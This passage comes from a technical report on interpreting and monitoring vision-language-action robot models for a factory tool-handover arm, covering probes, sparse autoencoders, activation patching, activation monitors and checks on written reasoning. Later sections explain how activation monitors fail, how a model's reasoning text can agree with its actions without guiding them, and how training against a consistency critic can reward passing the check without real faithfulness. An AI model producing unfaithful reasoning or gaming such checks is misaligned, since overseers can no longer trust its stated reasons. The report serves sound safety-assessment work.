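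That reply depends on someone having shown that the opaque detector is ten times better, including in conditions the test didn't cover. Readable structure can help with this. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes measuring safety by a model's maximum deviation, which is how far its output can stray from that of a trusted reference model. An average error rate doesn't give this limit. The paper finds that interpretable structure makes the maximum easier to compute.

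Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data, such as a table of ages and past convictions. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and she accepts that some applications might need a black box. No readable model turns camera images and free speech into movement nearly as well as a VLA. But the manufacturer can often make the task more structured. If the bench has six permitted tools in marked slots, a lookup table can choose the grip, and the manufacturer would struggle to prove that it needs a VLA. Her burden of proof therefore seems reasonable for the handover arm, provided the manufacturer applies it to the redesigned task and counts missed hazards as part of accuracy.

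### What readability costs at the bench

A planner with fixed skills is limited to what those skills allow. None of the nine skills in the planner by Taheri and colleagues hands an object to a person, so an engineer would have to write and test that skill first. Checking also takes time, since their system may revise a plan up to seven times for each set of rules while the worker waits. In return, if the handover skill always uses a preset grip, the knife claim depends on the software that locates the handle and no longer on the planner. The planner's reason for choosing the knife remains unknown.

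The decision trace adds very little computing time, because the controller evaluates its constraints anyway. However, it can explain only decisions made by rules about quantities that the system measures, which excludes most of what makes a VLA useful. An arm could keep its VLA and still have a trace, but the trace would explain only the arm's stops.

The concept check appeared to reduce performance little, if at all. Other methods that Farhad and colleagues cite succeeded in 81% to 84% of attempts on complicated shapes, though on different objects. The check covers only eight tools in one laboratory, and adding a ninth would require new photographs, more training and re-examining the features. It is still unclear whether any of those features represents a blade.

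The pump factory could combine these designs by using the VLA for brackets and screwdrivers, a preset grip for the knife, and a trace for every stop. The arm would then lose the ability to hand over unfamiliar knives. If the factory needs that ability, it has to find out what the VLA itself responds to.

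## Reading a robot model's internal representations

Anyone who has a VLA's weights can record its activations, the vectors that its layers produce for the image patches, the words and the coming movement. The engineer at the pump factory can use them to test whether a layer contains information about the blade, and whether the model uses that information when it chooses a grip. A layer might encode the colour of the worker's gloves because the gloves appear in the camera image, even if the colour never affects the movement. To show that the model uses a piece of information, the engineer has to change the activations and check whether the arm moves differently.

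Most experiments in this area use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Researchers call each attempt at a task an episode or a rollout.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a label from an activation vector h with a weighted sum. Suppose the engineer records h at 5,000 moments and labels each one with y, the distance between the gripper and the nearest hand. Software then finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

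Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the recordings. If the probe also predicts well on recordings the engineer kept out of training, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied probes and several other methods to five VLAs, using more than 420,000 rollouts. They changed the robots' prompts in five ways, for example by leaving the prompt empty, adding "don't" or naming another object. Probes on the late layers of every VLA distinguished the types of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The paper's success rates show that the prompt substantially affected behaviour on some tasks, although the paper describes behaviour as largely unaffected.

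| Model and tasks | Success with the correct prompt | Success with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO object tasks | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO goal tasks | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO object tasks | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO goal tasks | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO object tasks | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, easy MetaWorld tasks (another simulator) | 85.0% | 82.0% |

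The goal tasks all share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. OpenVLA-OFT on the object tasks is the clearest case of a model containing information it hardly uses. A probe can detect that the instruction is missing, but the robot succeeds almost as often without it. π0.5 also carried out a task in 29 of 30 trials when the prompt told it not to, so a robot might bring a worker a knife after being told not to.

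In an earlier abstract, based on three models and about 25,000 rollouts, Grant and colleagues described vision as completely dominant. In the latest version, they claim only that four of the five VLAs rely less on language than on vision when the scene makes the goal clear.

To test whether the model uses what a probe has found, the engineer can remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs:

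h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The website of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that probes accounted for 97–98% of the variation in the robots' actions, and for none of it after this direction was removed from the model's internal representations. The drop shows only that the probe used that direction, although the website presents it as confirmation of causality. The engineer needs to know whether the robot moves differently when the direction is removed.

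Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use linear methods to control the robot as well as to observe it. If the probe currently gives w·h + b and the engineer wants it to give c, the smallest change to h that achieves this is

h′ = h + (c − b − w·h) w / ‖w‖²

Grant and colleagues report that, on a real robot arm, a minimal controller of this kind changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose. This is much better evidence that the model uses a representation than a probe's accuracy is.

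### Projection onto the vocabulary

Probes need labelled recordings, which are expensive to collect with a robot. Vocabulary projection avoids them by using the model's own tokens as labels.

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + fₘ(x) wₘ

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is that neuron's "value vector", which stays the same for every input. At its last stage, the model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying a vector by a matrix E, which has one row per token. The engineer can compute E wᵢ in the same way and see which tokens score highest. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, one value vector's top tokens include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

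In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined ten random value vectors from each layer of π0 and PaliGemma. They used a lenient criterion, counting a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. Meaningful vectors were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, although π0's training had rewarded it only for producing robot actions. Tokens that stand for movements appeared in every layer, so there was no sharp boundary between understanding the task and controlling the arm.

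Häon and colleagues tested whether neurons that favour words such as "slow" also affect how a robot moves. They selected groups of 10 or 20 neurons with related words, fixed their activations at a constant value α, and let the model continue. They used OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they fixed the "fast" groups than when they fixed the "slow" groups. Häon and colleagues call the effect consistent, but the effect sizes range from −0.091 to 1.419, so at least one comparison apparently showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

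The team also tested π0-FAST, a version of π0 with action tokens, on a real UR5 arm after training it on 75 to 120 demonstrations of each task. Over ten rollouts per setting, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest steps. "High" and "fast" made little difference. Random neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the words helped identify relevant neurons. However, the speed figures describe movements the model proposed. The arm carried out only the movements from the unmodified model, so the experiment doesn't show how steering for speed would have affected a complete task.

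Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks. The method also needs a vocabulary, so it suits the language part of a VLA, or a model with action tokens, better than a separate flow-matching part that outputs continuous numbers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. A common version works in two steps:

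z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder calculates a value for every feature and keeps only the K largest, which form the sparse list z. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Other SAEs, such as the one in *RAVEL* (2024), set no fixed K and add a penalty on the total activity of the features. A typical loss is then

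‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. For a layer of π0.5 that produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, Grant and colleagues' smaller setting gives a list of 4,096 features, with 64 active at a time.

Training doesn't name the features, so Grant and colleagues score each one to find candidates for a concept such as "knife". They take the difference between the feature's average activation in episodes with and without the concept, divide it by the spread, and multiply by how often the feature is among the 64 active ones. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats SAE features as probes without known labels and notes that the list of features may be incomplete. The VLA may therefore recognise blades even if the engineer finds no feature for them.

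An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without capturing the information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 positions that represent the coming movement, ran them through an SAE, and put the result back into the model. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

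The way a model encodes its actions also affects how well it tolerates errors in SAE reconstructions. The original OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each part of a movement. Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE reconstruction made the robot fail every task unless the layer was the last one, even though the reconstructions accounted for 87–96% of the variation. A small error can push the model into a neighbouring bin, and it then bases its next action token on the wrong one. OpenVLA-OFT has the same 7-billion-parameter language backbone but outputs continuous numbers, and it still succeeded 99.2% of the time with an SAE in place.

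This doesn't make every experiment on token-based models impossible, since Häon and colleagues steered two of them without an SAE. An engineer can also leave the original activation in place and add only the effect of the edited features:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

This way, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the model.

#### Features that match particular demonstrations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied what the features in π0.5 and OpenVLA respond to. They could relate 95 of 120 random features to a recognisable event or visual state, but many of these were "memorised", meaning that they responded to a particular demonstration or scene. A "general" feature turns on briefly at similar events in many episodes, such as whenever the gripper closes on an object.

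To classify thousands of features, the team fitted a formula to 30 that they had labelled by hand. For LIBERO it is

log-odds of "general" = −4.20 + 1.89·onsets + 1.80·coverage + 0.52·strength − 0.36·duration

Onsets are the average number of times the feature turns on per episode. Coverage is the share of episodes in which it appears, strength is its average activation, and duration is the relative length of its active periods.

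| Model and training data | Features | Classified as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO goal tasks | 9,389 | 99.55% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID (larger and more varied) | 6,649 | 89.19% |

In the March 2026 abstract, Swann and colleagues accordingly write that the "large majority" of the features correspond to memorised sequences. They leave that claim out of the abstract on their project website and instead emphasise that VLAs contain both transferable and memorised representations. They report the same percentages in the website's table, so only the emphasis differs.

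The percentages are not a reliable estimate of how much of a robot's skill is memorised. The team left ambiguous features out of the 30 examples, which makes the classifier's task easier than it is for the full set. Swann and colleagues also say that some features with general meanings end up in the memorised class because of what the dataset contains, and they recommend using the figures to compare models. At the pump factory, for example, if only 3% of the demonstrations include a knife, a feature for blades would have low coverage and could look memorised even if it recognises every knife. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same measures to compare VLAs with models that also predict future images.

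#### Changing a feature while the robot works

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a feature by strengthening it or switching it off during a task. Swann and colleagues strengthened features of π0.5 in simulation by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations. One feature normally turned on when the gripper was above an object and ready to grasp. When they strengthened it in three tasks, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. Another feature normally became stronger as the robot carried something towards its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot collided with the basket there.

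These results are persuasive because the team could predict the change from the feature's apparent meaning. According to Grant and colleagues, in a later version of the study the team also changed which object π0.5 chose on a real robot arm, with an empty prompt.

The effects of switching a feature off are harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. But in most layers of π0.5's action-generating part, at least 40% of the removals cut the success rate by half or more. If a robot stops working after a removal, it evidently needed the feature, but we can't tell from the failure what the feature meant.

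The same difficulty affects *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin et al., 2026), which links features to events in the robot's behaviour. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, suppressing these features made OpenVLA and π0.5 succeed less often, but steering towards a chosen meaning through the feed-forward layers failed. The drop in success is evidence that the features affect performance, but only weak evidence that their labels are correct.

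### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose the engineer runs the VLA once with "pass me the knife" and once with an empty instruction, on the same camera image. He then repeats the second run but replaces the activations of one layer, a, with those from the first. If M measures some aspect of the output, such as the error in the predicted movement, the effect of the layer is

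effect = M(a_empty replaced by a_knife) − M(a_empty)

A large effect on the robot's movement shows that the patched layer carries information from the instruction that influences the movement. Unlike a probe, patching directly tests whether the model uses the information, but it doesn't show what the information means. The engineer learns that from the difference between the two runs, so he should change only one thing between them.

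Grant and colleagues used patching to restore a missing instruction. With an empty prompt, π0.5 completed 6% of the goal tasks. It completed 80% when they copied in the activations of its vision-language part from a run with the correct prompt. They call this part the visual pathway and interpret the result as evidence that vision dominates. But the copied activations could have contained information from the instruction as well as the image, since the run they came from included the instruction.

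Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where instructions influence π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and changed the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and leaving the instruction blank. Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym.

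The study can't show what the arm at the handover bench would do if the worker asked for a hammer and there was none, because no robot carried out the predicted actions. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. They say their results show whether words influence an action, not whether the model interprets them correctly.

They also tested a popular shortcut. Full patching needs a separate run for each layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient ∇M, which gives the change in M for a tiny change in each activation:

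effect ≈ (a_clean − a_changed)·∇M

Here a_clean comes from the run with the original instruction. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with full patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 in π0.5. An engineer who relied on these estimates for a π0.5 arm could study the wrong layers.

#### Replaying one task in another scene

In their best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during task A and copied them into the model at every step of task B, while the cameras showed B's scene. π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random vectors of the same size produced movements that resembled task A about half the time, no better than chance. On a real UR10e arm, the copied activations made the robot perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without the copied activations, the robot did not perform the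 recorded task in any of 49 trials. When the team moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", which are tied to places in the workspace rather than to the object's current position. The replay is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The action-generating part of π0.5 has 18 layers, and the team overwrote the activations of the last two at every position that represents the movement. Little computation follows those layers, so copying their activations nearly replays the recorded movement itself, especially on the real arm, where the team also reused the random starting noise. Such a replay would go to the old position however well the rest of the model represented the scene. Without the copied activations, the real arm went to the object's new position.

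Tests that move objects without changing the model give stronger evidence of memorised positions. Grant and colleagues cite one in which small shifts cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO to zero, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask to see the arm work with the tool tray a few centimetres out of place, regardless of what the factory has found in the model's internal representations.

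SmolVLA followed the copied task in only 52% of cases, and GR00T N1.5 in only 57%. The team attributes SmolVLA's low rate to the way it mixes information from its language and action parts. The software could also overwrite only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, which may have lowered the rate.

### Monitors that watch internal features

An engineer can also use activations to raise an alarm while the robot works. The monitor calculates a risk score at each step t from the SAE features,

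rₜ = σ(w·zₜ + b)

where σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the arm pauses if the score exceeds a threshold. Such a monitor has to meet a different standard of evidence from an explanation. It can give useful warnings even if the model makes no use of the features, provided that they reliably differ between good and bad rollouts.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for such differences. It trains an SAE with 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time, on 500 rollouts and examines whether individual features correspond to recognisable patterns of success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also works with SAE features, and uses steering to test whether the model relies on a feature. This test matters if the monitor is meant to explain to the engineer why the arm is about to fail as well as predict the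 failure.

The main problem for a safety case is the definition of failure. A monitor that learns from successful and failed tasks would probably classify a knife delivered blade first as a success, because the worker received the knife. The factory would have to label its rollouts by hazard, and it may have very few examples of the dangerous ones.

False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. Suppose one handover in 1,000 goes wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of those but interrupts 2% of the good ones. In 100,000 handovers it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 1,998 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 23 would be real, so workers would soon learn to ignore the monitor.

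The warning may also come late. If the VLA plans half a second of movement at a time and the monitor reads its activations only when it plans, an arm moving at 250 mm/s can travel 12.5 cm before the next reading. The monitor depends on the same cameras as the VLA, so glare can blind both. The monitor is therefore better treated as an extra precaution than as a protective stop.

Some researchers use activations to correct the robot instead of stopping it. Grant and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2026) raised the success rates of three VLAs by pushing one layer's activations towards patterns from successful rollouts. This correction changes the model's behaviour, so a manufacturer that used it would have to repeat its safety tests with the correction switched on.

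### What an engineer could claim about a "near a hand" feature

Suppose the engineer trains an SAE on the handover arm's VLA and finds a feature whose strongest activations all occur when the gripper is close to the worker's hand. This pattern alone doesn't justify labelling the feature "near a hand" or telling the assessor that the VLA represents when a hand is close.

The work by Swann and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. The feature that became stronger as π0.5 carried an object towards its destination had nothing to do with hands. At the handover bench the destination is a hand, so a feature like that would look just like a hand detector in every normal recording. Another of their features, for an open gripper above its target, also turned on when the gripper passed over other objects.

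The engineer can test whether a feature represents a hand or the delivery itself by building two scenes that never occur in normal work. In the first, the arm delivers a bracket to an empty tray, and in the second, it passes a hand resting away from the delivery point. A true hand feature should stay off in the first scene and turn on in the second. The tests need a padded dummy hand because changing the feature might make the arm speed up or hit the hand.

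| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature indicates a hand near the gripper | Scenes with and without a hand, at the delivery point and elsewhere, with different gloves and lighting | It turns on at an empty tray, or stays off near a gloved hand |
| Activating the feature makes the arm slow down | Strengthen it when no hand is near, and repeat with random directions of the same size | The speed doesn't change, or random directions change it as much |
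| The arm needs this feature to slow down near a hand | Switch it off as the arm approaches the dummy hand | The arm slows down as before |
| The findings apply to new gloves and tools | Repeat the tests with items that appear in none of the training recordings | The feature or its effect disappears |

A negative result in the third row would refute only the claim about this feature, because the VLA might still detect hands through other features that carry the same information.

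If every test succeeds, the engineer could write: "In this version of the model, the feature was active in all 300 test scenes with a hand within 15 cm of the gripper, and strengthening it slowed the arm." By the rule of three from the section on requirements, 300 scenes without a miss support a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, for scenes like those tested. This evidence is far too weak to replace the separation and force limits. It also doesn't establish that the arm always slows down, because other influences in the model could outweigh the feature.

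The finding is more useful for choosing tests. If the feature weakens with blue gloves, the engineer has a reason to run more knife handovers with them, because the VLA may fail to turn the blade away. Those handovers provide direct evidence about the hazard, even if the feature's label turns out to be wrong.

### Practical limits

All four techniques require access to the model's activations, and most require its weights. The factory can get both by downloading the models used in these studies. If it rents a model that runs on the supplier's servers, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does, it will have to negotiate access or rely on the supplier's analysis, which an independent assessor may be unable to repeat.

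An intervention can also fail without anyone noticing. Grant and colleagues found that some VLAs bypass the standard software for a layer, so a change made there never reaches the robot. An engineer who didn't know this might conclude that a feature has no effect. Engineers can guard against this simply by replacing a layer's activations with zeros and confirming that the output changes.

The evidence covers only a few kinds of robot. Most of the results come from LIBERO and similar simulators, and the experiments on real hardware used tabletop arms, often with a single model. Häon and colleagues tested two pick-and-place tasks on their UR5, and the replay experiment on the UR10e covered one pair of tasks. None of the experiments described here involved handing an object to a person. The factory would have to test handovers itself and repeat the tests after retraining, since retraining can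 change the model's features.

The effort required depends on how much the engineer wants to know. Grant and colleagues compared six models, which took about 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors and more than 7 terabytes of storage. A probe for one question about one layer needs little computing. Most of the work is labelling the recordings and building the unusual scenes that could prove the label wrong.

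## Checking the reasoning that a robot model writes out

Some VLAs write a few lines of text before they move, such as "the knife is left of the tray, so move left and lower the gripper". Researchers call this text embodied chain of thought. It appeals to safety engineers because it is in plain words and comes before the movement, so a person or a program could in principle spot a bad plan and stop the arm. Reading it also requires no access to the model's activations.

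The model's written reasoning can fail in three ways. It may misdescribe the scene, it may have no influence on the movement, or the arm may not carry out the action the text describes. Each failure needs its own test, because a model can pass one test and fail the others.

### How a model learns to write before it moves

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe the usual format. The model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current sub-task, names a simple movement and lists what it sees. Then it produces the action. In symbols,

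p(text, action | images, instruction) = p(text | images, instruction) × p(action | text, images, instruction)

The images and the instruction appear in the last factor too, so the model can choose its action from them and ignore the text.

Recorded robot demonstrations don't include any reasoning, so developers have other models write it. Duan and colleagues used one model to describe the scenes and a language model from DeepSeek to compose the reasoning for successful demonstrations. The VLA therefore learns from a language model's guess at the reasons behind a recorded movement. Training then usually scores the text and the action separately. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, minimise

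L = λ₁ · (error in the text) + λ₂ · (error in the action)

with both weights set to 0.5. Neither term rewards the model for doing what it wrote. It could learn to write good commentary and to move well as two nearly separate skills.

Writing out the reasoning also takes time. In simulation, the original method needed about 5.0 seconds per step on one graphics card. Duan and colleagues found that much of the text hardly changes between steps (only 8.4% of the plan changes, on average), so they reused the old text and generated the parts in parallel. This cut the time to 2.2 seconds, and to 0.7 seconds in a version that lets the robot act while the text updates in the background. Average task success rose from 70.3% to 80.0% in the first version and 77.5% in the second. However, a movement may rely on text written for an earlier image. If the worker closes her hand in the meantime, "her hand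 is open" is out of date, so the log should record which text each movement used.

### Text that misdescribes the scene

The obvious way to check a robot model's written reasoning is to compare it with the camera images. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to do this for two models. DeepThinkVLA writes a short text before every run of ten arm movements, and only 69.3% of its claims about what the gripper was holding were correct. In one case, it wrote that it was grasping a box of cream cheese when the gripper was still approaching the box. The texts written by Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, were correct 75.9% of the time.

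The team also built a monitor called TRUST, which estimates after every word how likely the finished text is to be correct. If the estimate falls too low, TRUST steers the model towards words that are more likely to lead to a correct text. It needs no access to the model's weights or activations. On Alpamayo 1.5, the monitor flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones. At that model's error rate, about one in 22 of the texts the monitor passed was wrong. Steering raised the share of correct texts to 90.0%, but it made 5.6% of the previously correct texts wrong.

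"Correct" here means that the judging model, Claude Opus 5, agreed with the text. The team dropped claims that couldn't be judged true or false from the images. A factory can often check a claim better with a sensor. For example, the width of the gripper's opening is good evidence of whether the gripper is holding a bracket.

Like the safety controller's decision trace, the model's written reasoning can be wrong about the scene and still give the true reason for a stop. For example, if glare makes the model detect a hand that isn't there, the text can correctly give that detection as the reason the robot stopped.

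### Text that does not influence the movement

*Fast ECoT* includes a simple measure of influence. The software interrupts the model after i parts of its text, forces it to act at once, and compares that action, Aᵢ, with the action A that follows the complete text:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The right-hand side is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. Suppose the final movement is 10 mm forward and 4 mm to the right, or (10, 4). With no text, the model would move (9, 4), so AF₀ = 1 + 0 = 1. If it is interrupted after the plan, it moves (2, −6), so the distance is 8 + 10 = 18.

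Duan and colleagues treat a large distance as a sign that the action depends on the text still to come. This would mean that the rest of the text matters a great deal once the model has written its plan, even though the model would have made almost the same movement without writing anything. Their own results are similar in that the distance was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning. They attribute this to the model's origins in OpenVLA, which acts without text.

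The measure has other weaknesses. Interrupting the model puts it in a situation that wasn't in its training, so it may move oddly regardless of what the missing text would have said. The sum also mixes distances, angles and gripper commands, so depending on the units, turning the knife round could count for less than a harmless detour. A large total also doesn't show which words affected the movement.

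Replacing words gives a clearer answer. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from language. They swapped object names in the instruction, the model's written reasoning, or both, and ran 600 episodes in each condition.

| Instruction | Text before the movement | Success |
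|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Text that the model wrote for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The robot had the same wrong instruction in the last two rows, but in the last row the inserted text named the right goal. Success was 47.8 percentage points higher in that row, and it rose on all ten tasks. The text therefore influences what this robot does but doesn't fully control it. Before the experiment, the team had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the actual gap was 38.0 points. The inserted text also reached the model by a slightly different route from the text the model writes itself, which may have changed the size of the effect.

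A person can correct a robot by editing the reasoning it writes out. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which text rewritten from human feedback raised another VLA's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Because the text affects what the robot does, it is also a security concern, and the factory has to control who can edit it as carefully as who can give instructions.

Karnik and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result from the same model, DeepThinkVLA. TRUST raised the accuracy of the model's claims about its grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its choices of the next action from 68.8% to 85.9%, but the robot succeeded about as often as before across 1,509 simulated episodes. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to better text. In one scene, the model was turning left on a yellow arrow but planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the team substituted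 text about the arrow, the model planned to slow towards a stop. On 300 difficult driving clips, steering the text cut the collision rate by 30.4%.

The two results for DeepThinkVLA are probably compatible. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, in scenes where the robot had no other way of knowing the goal. Karnik and colleagues mostly left the object's name unchanged and gave the robot a correct instruction throughout. They summarise the earlier work as showing that DeepThinkVLA's movements respond to the object names in its text, but not to spatial words or the order of the steps. If the handover arm behaved like this, the text "take the knife and turn its handle to the right" could determine which object the arm picks up without affecting how the arm turns it. The engineer therefore has to test the words that the safety claim relies on.

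### Movements that do not carry out the text

Wu and colleagues studied robots that write a correct plan and then do something else, such as announcing that they will pick up the soup and then grasping the cream cheese. They define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. This differs from faithfulness in the sense of whether the written reasoning matches the real cause of the action, because a robot can do what it announced for reasons unrelated to the announcement.

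Their method, SEAL, tries to close the gap while the robot works:

1. The model writes its next step, for example "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate movement sequences, each lasting until it would next write something.
3. A simulator plays out every candidate.
4. GPT-4o compares images from before and after each candidate with the written step, and accepts or rejects it.
5. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o accepts.

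The team tested SEAL on simulated household tasks, with 50 trials of each. The base model was π0, which they had trained to write plans. With their largest training set, the check raised average success from 89% to 97% on ten familiar tasks, and from 38% to 53% on 13 new combinations of familiar skills. When they changed the background and camera angle, the check raised success from 25% to 45%. The check can only choose among movements that the model proposes. With the smallest training set, it didn't help with new combinations; success was 16% with it and 18% without it.

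The average computing time per step was 147 milliseconds with one candidate and 347 with ten. Each query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds, long enough for a worker waiting for a part to notice, but the averages are much lower because that time was spread over many steps.

The experiments also had a perfect simulator because the "real" world was itself simulated. At a physical bench, the factory would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the bench, and either would have to predict how the worker moves her hand. GPT-4o was sometimes wrong about whether the gripper was touching an object. Its input also covered only the start and end of each movement, so it would have accepted a handover in which the blade swept past the worker's wrist on the way.

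For simple claims in the text, a measurement is faster and easier to defend. Karnik and colleagues checked each grasp or release announced in DeepThinkVLA's text against the width between the gripper's fingers. They counted the announcement as followed if the width changed by more than 2 mm in the right direction during the next ten movements.

### A critic that checks the text step by step

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that a match between the final action and the text is too weak a test, because the steps in between may be false or disconnected. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "yield", and then plans a path. They check five pairs for consistency:

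- the camera image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

The output passes only if all five pairs are consistent. The team trained a vision-language model, Pinocchio, to check the pairs, using verdicts from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 sample texts, Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.87.

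The team trained the driving model further, using Pinocchio's scores as a reward. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs then passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to match the expert driver's path. That version's paths were slightly more accurate. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and graded these results, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

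To test rare events, the team had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. Foutter and colleagues report that their model was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5, meaning that its text and path both reacted properly to the hazard 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Those percentages correspond to about five scenes out of 66 and three out of 65. A difference of two scenes is very weak evidence that one model is better, and both models failed this test in more than nine scenes out of ten. The models also only planned paths for recorded scenes, so they never had to deal with the consequences of their driving.

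Pinocchio has access to the image, the text and the path, but not to the computation that produced them. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check while choosing its path without using the text.

### Why agreement does not prove that the text mattered

Suppose that whenever the worker's hand is open, the arm writes "her hand is open" and moves forward. The text may have caused the movement, or the camera image may have caused both. If the image caused both, the arm would have moved the same way even if the text had been deleted. Seeing the text and movement agree, however many times, can't show which explanation is right.

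There is evidence that a robot model's text can agree with its movement without guiding it. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on simulated tasks where the robot puts a named object in a basket. Swapping the object names in the model's text reduced success by only 3.2 points, compared with about 20 points on the tasks where only language gives the goal. An assessor watching the basket tasks would have seen text and movement agree and might have concluded that the text was guiding the arm. Foutter and colleagues found that training a model only on its path raised the share of consistent outputs from 27.7% to 43.4%, although nothing in that training rewarded consistency.

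Training a model to pass consistency checks makes this problem worse. Rewarding consistent text can teach the model to produce it regardless of how it chooses its movements, so a high score is weaker evidence after such training. Before the factory accepts a score from a critic like Pinocchio as evidence, it should ask whether the supplier used such a critic in training.

Engineers can test the written reasoning by intervening on it, as in activation patching. They keep the images and the instruction fixed, change the reasoning text, and check whether the movement changes to match. The strict definition by Foutter and colleagues requires that it does. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows. DeepThinkVLA falls well short of that standard, since it still completed the commanded task in 76.5% of episodes when its own text named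 the wrong objects.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

In 2026, several research groups moved the reasoning out of text altogether. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that words are too coarse for controlling a robot. A step such as "pick up the bowl" covers many successive movements and gives little help with the next movement, and language conveys exact shapes and motions poorly.

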